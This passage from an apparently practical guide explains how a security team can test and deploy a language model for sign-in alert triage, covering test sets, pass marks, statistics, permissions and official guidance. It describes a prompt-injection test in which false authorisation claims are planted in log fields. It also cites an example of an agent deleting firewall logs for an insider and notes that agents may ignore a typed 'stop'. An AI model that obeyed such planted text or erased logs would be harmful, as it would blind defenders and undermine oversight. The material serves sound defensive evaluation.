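The provider of a hosted model may offer both a dated version and a general name that later points to a newer version. The team should use the dated version where it can, and note when the provider plans to retire it. In its guidance on AI for cyber defence, the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) recommends tracking models, data sources, outside services and hosting arrangements. One way to do this is with an AI bill of materials, which lists what a system depends on.

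### Collecting past cases

The SOC collects 400 past sign-in alerts, 100 from real attacks and 300 from harmless activity. For each one, it saves the evidence as it stood when the alert appeared, because case files often contain later material that reveals the answer, such as a closing note or a password reset an hour afterwards. A model that reads this material would do well on the test but badly on live alerts, which don't include it.

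Two analysts then judge each case without seeing the original verdict or each other's, and a third settles disagreements. The team also records how often the first two disagree, because if experienced analysts disagree on 8% of the cases, a gap of two points between models probably means very little.

In past records, any real attacks that everybody missed are mixed in with the harmless alerts, so a test built only from these records would automatically give the current process a perfect score. The team can partly correct this by adding alerts from red-team exercises and by replaying recorded attacks on test accounts.

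Jajodia and colleagues built their benchmark with several precautions that a SOC could copy. They checked the answers against the files and confirmed that each task was solvable with the tools provided. They replaced revealing file names such as "steal.pcap" with neutral ones such as "capture.pcap". They also removed hints about how many items to find, replacing a question about the attacker's two addresses with one about whether any addresses looked suspicious. To stop models from recalling published solutions, they replaced the names of companies and users with general terms. A private test set has less need of this, and names can be evidence. Knowing that a user is the company's accountant, for example, may explain her travel.

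The team should write its prompt using a separate batch of about 50 cases and keep the 400 for the test. NIST has adopted a similar principle in an evaluation programme that uses unseen data, although PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that the programme will start with models that process images as well as text. If the SOC tests a hosted model, the cases go to the provider, whose retention terms apply to the test as they do to live work.

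### An example with 10,000 alerts

The team should set its pass marks before it sees any results, because people who have spent two months on a project tend to find reasons to accept whatever score it gets. The marks must also account for how rare attacks are. If the SOC receives 10,000 alerts in a month and 100 are real, a model that catches 95% of the real ones and wrongly flags 10% of the rest will flag 95 real alerts and 990 false ones.

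| | Real attacks | Harmless alerts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 990 | 1,085 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 8,910 | 8,915 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 95 of the 1,085 flagged alerts, or 8.8%, are real, compared with 1% of the original queue. An analyst who starts with the flagged alerts therefore finds attacks nearly nine times as often. If the analysts read the remaining 8,915 alerts later, the model has changed only the order of their work.

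If the model closes those 8,915 alerts, it dismisses five real attacks. The team could truthfully report that 99.94% of the closed alerts were harmless, and spot checks would probably miss the attacks. A random check of 500 closed alerts has only about a 25% chance of including any of the five. For a 95% chance, the analysts would have to check about 4,000, which would use up much of the time the model saved.

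Whether five missed attacks is too many depends on how many the analysts miss now. Suppose they have time to read only 6,000 alerts, take them in order of arrival and recognise every attack they open. They currently miss about 40 attacks. If the model closed everything it didn't flag, they would miss five. If it only ranked the alerts, they could read the 1,085 flagged ones and then 4,915 of the others, and would miss about two. Ranking is therefore safer than closing with the same staff and model, and closing makes sense mainly if the company wants the analysts to do other work.

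One intrusion often causes several alerts. The five missed alerts might belong to intrusions that the model flagged through other alerts, or all five might come from one intrusion that it missed completely. The team should therefore count missed intrusions as well as missed alerts.

The team should also avoid quoting the share of flagged alerts that were real attacks in its test. In the 400-case set, the same model would flag 95 attacks and 30 harmless alerts, so 76% of the flagged alerts would be real attacks. In the live queue, the figure falls to 8.8% because attacks are much rarer there.

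### Pass marks and measurements

For D2 ranking, the SOC might set marks like these. The numbers are invented, and another team could reasonably choose different ones.

| Measure | Test | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Missed attacks | 100 real alerts | At most 5, and no more than the analysts miss |
| False alarms | 300 harmless alerts | At most 30 |
| Invented indicators | Every address, hash and account named in the answers | None |
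| Over-refusal | 150 ordinary requests | At most 6 |
| Consistency | Five runs of each case | Same verdict all five times in 90% of cases |
| Planted instructions | The 100 real alerts again, with hostile text added | At most 2 extra misses |

The model should be able to answer "uncertain", which sends the alert to a person. When counting misses, the team can treat "uncertain" as a flag, but it also needs to limit how often the model gives that answer, because a model that gave it for every alert would have no misses. If the model crashes or times out, the alert should also go to a person, and the team should record the failure.

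A simple script can find most invented indicators by extracting every address, hash and account name from an answer and searching for each one in the evidence. It won't catch a real address given the wrong role, such as a victim's address listed as the attacker's, so someone also has to read a sample of the answers. For an agent, the reader should also compare the answer with the record of tool calls to check that the agent ran the searches it reports.

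The 150 requests for the refusal test should cover incident response as well as routine work. Published refusal rates were much higher for malware analysis than for log analysis, and Hugging Face had trouble with logs full of attack commands. The team should use the account and access tier it would have in an incident. A person should read the answers, because detecting refusals by counting apologetic phrases misclassifies many of them.

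For the planted-instruction test, the team adds text wherever an attacker could write it, such as the browser description, an email subject or a file name. A false claim that the login is an authorised test is a better choice than an order to ignore previous instructions, because such an order failed completely in one published experiment. The team runs each case with and without the added text to separate the text's effect from the model's ordinary mistakes. It should also plant text in some harmless alerts, since an intruder might want to overwhelm the analysts with false alarms.

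When the SOC compares two models, it should change only the model between runs. Elastic does this, and it also removes clues to a model's identity, such as vendor names in tags, before anyone judges the answers. Each of Elastic's tests needs its own alert data, and mixing data from different tests would spoil the results without producing an error, so its software prints the number of alerts and waits for someone to approve the run.

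Elastic also gives its agents working tools. The agents open real cases and create real Slack channels, which the software archives afterwards. A SOC that copies this method should connect the tools to a test workspace, or a test might page whoever is on call.

### What the sample size allows

If the model catches all 100 real attacks in the test, the team can rule out only miss rates above about 3%, at 95% confidence. A model that misses 3% of attacks would still catch 100 in a row just under 5% of the time (0.97^100). With a 3% miss rate, a SOC with 100 real alerts a month would miss about 36 a year.

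Lowering that limit to 1% takes 299 real attacks without a miss, and lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000. Few companies have records of that many attacks, so most teams cannot show from their own cases that a model is safe enough to close alerts unsupervised. They can instead give the model less authority, which is easier than collecting more attacks.

The calculation is also valid only if the cases are independent. If 60 of the 100 attacks came from one phishing campaign, the model may have recognised them all by the same features, so the sample provides much less evidence than 100 independent attacks would.

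The same problem affects the refusal test. Six refusals in 150 requests is 4%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.8% to 8.5%. A model that passes with six refusals might really refuse one request in 12. If the SOC needs to be confident the true rate is below 5%, it can accept no more than two refusals in 150.

CAISI has published statistical methods for this kind of problem, using models that estimate how difficult each question is and how accurate a language model would be beyond the questions tested. ExecutiveGov, a news site, reports that NIST distinguishes two measures of accuracy that may differ and need separate calculations. For the SOC, these are accuracy on its 400 cases and accuracy on next year's alerts. Running each case five times improves the estimate of the first, but helps less with the second because the test still includes only 100 different attacks.

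A team can measure how stable a model's answers are by running each case several times. If a model is right 90% of the time on each run, and the runs are independent, it is right five times in a row only 59% of the time. Real errors may be less random. At the other extreme, the model could always be right on the same 90% of cases and always wrong on the rest, so it would be right five times in a row on 90% of cases.

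These two models have the same average score but need different fixes. Taking the majority verdict from five runs would raise the first model's accuracy to about 99%, at five times the cost. It would not help the second, which needs a better prompt, more evidence or a person to handle the kind of case it gets wrong.

### Comparing the model with present practice

The analysts should judge the same 400 cases, with the same evidence and about as much time as they usually have. Anyone who labelled the cases can't take part, because they know the answers. Ideally the cases arrive mixed into normal work, since analysts who know they are being tested will probably be more careful than usual.

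The cases that help compare the model with the analysts are those where only one of them is right. Suppose there are 16 such cases, and the model is right in 12 and the analysts in four. If the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven in either direction would still happen about 8% of the time, so the SOC would need more cases before concluding that the model was better.

The team should also compare how long each alert takes, from opening it to making a final decision, including the time the analyst spends checking the model's answer.

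### Running the model alongside analysts

After the model passes a test on past cases, it can start reading live alerts without affecting how they are handled. It writes its verdicts to a file, while analysts work as usual and see those verdicts only after making their own decisions. Otherwise they might follow the model, and the team would mistake their agreement for accuracy.

Afterwards, someone investigates every alert on which the analysts and the model disagreed. They also investigate a random sample of the alerts that both classified as harmless, because both can make the same mistake.

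A month of this gives a good estimate of false alarms, running costs, delays and crashes, and shows whether the model can handle a log format that changed last week. It gives a much weaker estimate of missed attacks. The example month includes 100 real alerts, but a SOC that confirms two a month would need more than four years to see that many. Most teams will have to estimate the miss rate from past cases and red-team exercises.

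The team can then show analysts the model's verdicts for a random half of the alerts and compare the two halves. It should include some test alerts that it knows the model gets wrong, to see whether analysts still catch the mistakes. The Australian Cyber Security Centre suggests that buyers ask vendors how they prevent automation bias, which is people's tendency to trust a machine's answer too readily, but a team can learn more about its own staff from these test alerts than from a vendor's reply.

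### Approving the configuration

The test results belong to the whole system and not to the model alone. The scores that Kassianik and colleagues recorded under one model name changed after their account passed a verification check. The SOC's approval should therefore cover a specific configuration. An acceptance checklist could ask for:

- the task, the authority level and the uses that the approval excludes
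- the model's exact version or file fingerprints, its licence and where it runs
- the account, its access tier and the provider's retention terms
- the prompt, the settings and the rules for shortening long logs
- each tool, with the permissions that its credentials actually have
- the test results beside the pass marks, including the ones the system failed
- the outputs that a person must check, and who does so on each shift
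- the fallback, with the date of its last test
- the person who approved the deployment, and the date when the approval expires

Naming an approver also answers one CISO's question from the interviews about who is responsible when a model makes a mistake. DIGIT, a technology news site, reports that the NCSC wants a human accountable for the decision to deploy an agent and for the access it receives.

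### Limits outside the model

An instruction in a prompt can fail. In Anthropic's experiments, a reminder to stay within scope became much less effective after three turns. Software outside the model can enforce a limit regardless of the model's reasoning, so a security team should set important limits through permissions.

For the sign-in project, this means an account that can only read sign-in records, so it can't search the payroll database, send data to outside addresses or change a log. In an example from the Australian Cyber Security Centre, a malicious insider asks an agent that installs security patches and has broad write access to apply a patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both because its permissions allow it. A SOC's agent is exposed to a similar risk every day because the logs it reads can contain requests from intruders. Security people call this a confused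 deputy problem, in which somebody with few rights gets a system with more rights to act for them.

If the SOC later moves to D3, a person has to approve each lasting action, such as disabling an account or deleting an email. The team has to decide in advance which actions need approval, and the Australian Cyber Security Centre warns against leaving that decision to the agent. The approver should see the original log entries beside the agent's recommendation, since a summary can omit the detail that makes the action wrong. If approval requests arrive every two minutes, people will start approving them without checking, so a system that needs constant approval may have been given the wrong task.

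At D4, limiting how many actions an agent can take reduces the harm from its mistakes. An agent that can disable only two accounts an hour might still lock out the accountant by mistake, but it can't lock out the whole finance department before somebody notices. Temporary credentials reduce the harm if they are stolen. Giving the agent a separate identity lets investigators distinguish its actions from an analyst's or an intruder's.

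The team also needs a switch to stop the agent. *NCSC*, a CIR Magazine article on the agency's August advice, reports that organisations should be able to rapidly "pull the plug" if an agent behaves unexpectedly. The switch should cancel the agent's credentials and stop its process. Typing "stop" into the chat is unreliable because an agent that is already misbehaving may not follow the instruction.

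### Retesting and a fallback

Any change to the model, prompt, tools, permissions or access tier produces a configuration that the SOC hasn't tested. A large change calls for rerunning the full set of tests. After a small change, such as a corrected sentence in the prompt, the team might run 100 cases and all the planted-instruction tests, because small wording changes can affect the results of those tests most unpredictably.

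Providers can also change a hosted system without telling customers, so the SOC should run a short check every week, though it will miss some drops in accuracy. For example, a team might test a model that is usually right 90% of the time on 50 fresh cases each week, and investigate when the model gets ten or more wrong. This rule would raise a false alarm in about 2% of weeks. If the model's accuracy fell to 80%, the rule would trigger an investigation in a given week only about 56% of the time. Using the same 50 cases each week and comparing the verdicts one by one is more sensitive, since most verdicts shouldn't change.

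The test set also becomes a worse guide to new alerts each time the team adjusts the prompt to fix a failed case. Replacing a quarter of the cases every few months keeps it useful, and recent attacks are the best replacements.

A fallback is what the SOC uses when the model is unavailable, refuses the work or starts giving bad answers. If the fallback is a second model, as Hugging Face advises, it must pass the same tests, and what it is allowed to do should depend on its own results. Many SOCs can't run a large model, but they can go back to reading alerts in order of the severity their SIEM assigns, if enough people still know how.

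The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends testing how defensive work continues when AI tools fail, are compromised or produce unreliable output. The SOC could switch off its main model for a morning, without warning the shift, and measure how long it takes to resume processing alerts. This could reveal problems such as an expired password or a full disk before an intrusion occurs.

### Guidance from NIST and the NCSC

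NIST's advice is closest to this procedure on measurement. CAISI, part of NIST, released a draft called NIST AI 800-2 in January 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* explains that the draft has three groups of practices: defining objectives and choosing benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. The draft's main audience includes technical staff at organisations that deploy AI, so a SOC is among its intended readers.

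The initial public draft of NIST AI 800-2 covers only automated tests, and NIST accepts that these can't meet every objective. The draft doesn't cover running a model beside analysts, limiting the model's permissions or rehearsing a fallback. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) presents findings on the reliability of AI agents as directly relevant to the draft.

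The NCSC's advice is stronger on control. It helped write the agencies' guidance on agents in May. The New Zealand National Cyber Security Centre's *Opportunities for AI in Cyber Defence* (2026) lists it as a co-author of the August edition of the guidance on AI for cyber defence, which the Australian agency had first published alone. In its own text, the Australian agency tells organisations to test tools in their own environment before production, with noisy data, incomplete information and malicious activity, and warns that vendors' claims and demonstrations are not enough. The text gives no acceptable miss rate or number of test cases, so a SOC has to work those out itself.

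The two documents are hard to reconcile on whether an agent may triage alerts. The guidance on agents limits them to low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Sign-in histories are sensitive and a missed intrusion is serious, so a strict reading would exclude even a read-only triage agent. Yet the guidance on cyber defence describes AI that triages alerts and runs several response playbooks at once, with people overseeing high-impact decisions. The guidance on agents covers every kind of organisation, which may explain its caution. A SOC that chooses D2 has a reasonable case under both documents, but it should record why it considers the task acceptable.

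After the summer's incidents, the NCSC added interim advice on agents on 20 August. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that the NCSC recommends isolated environments, human oversight and tightly controlled access, and that formal guidance will eventually replace this advice. SC Media UK's *UK NCSC urges caution with autonomous AI agents* adds that organisations shouldn't rely only on a model's built-in safeguards. This matters most to teams in trusted-access programmes.

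None of this means that officials oppose defensive AI. The UK government's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes how the Government Cyber Coordination Centre, a partnership that includes the NCSC, is working on using frontier models safely for cyber defence across government.

### A reduced version for small teams

A two-person team is unlikely ever to do all this. If each label takes ten minutes, labelling 400 cases twice takes about 133 hours. For their investigation dataset, Jajodia and colleagues needed six months, four rounds of review and help from an expert with more than 25 years' experience. The Australian guidance on cyber defence is intended for large organisations, infrastructure and government.

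Running the model costs relatively little. At the 31 cents per question that Kassianik and colleagues paid with Claude Opus 4.8, five runs of 400 cases would cost about $620. NIST notes that automated tests may be particularly useful when an organisation is short of time, expertise or resources, but someone still has to supply the correct answers.

If a small team leaves 40% of its alerts unread, a mediocre ranking from the model might help it more than a perfect test that it never finishes. The sensible compromise is to limit the model's authority enough that a small test is sufficient.

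For read-only use at D0 to D2, a team could manage the following in a day or two:

- Check the licence, the retention terms and the exact version, and write down the one task that the model will do.
- Run 30 past alerts with known answers, including every real attack on record.
- Add a false claim of authorisation to ten malicious alerts, and see whether any verdict changes.
- Send ten requests that contain real malware or attack commands, and note the refusals.
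- Search the logs for every indicator that the model names before anyone acts on it.
- Keep a list of mistakes, and repeat the tests when the version changes.

A model that handles thirty alerts without a mistake could still have a true error rate of nearly 10%. That is tolerable while a person decides every case and the model can't close or change anything, but not if the analysts gradually stop checking, because the system then has D4 authority in practice and has only been tested enough for D2. *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*, in Infosecurity Magazine, quotes a rule from the agency that a team of any size can use: if the team can't understand, monitor or contain an agent's actions, the agent is "not ready for deployment".

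Small companies that pay an outside firm to watch their systems can ask that firm for its test results. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's questions for vendors include which security outcomes the AI measurably improves and how it communicates uncertainty. The centre also advises asking for numbers from operational use. A firm with hundreds of customers sees far more real attacks than any one of them, so it is much more reasonable to expect the firm to know its miss rate.
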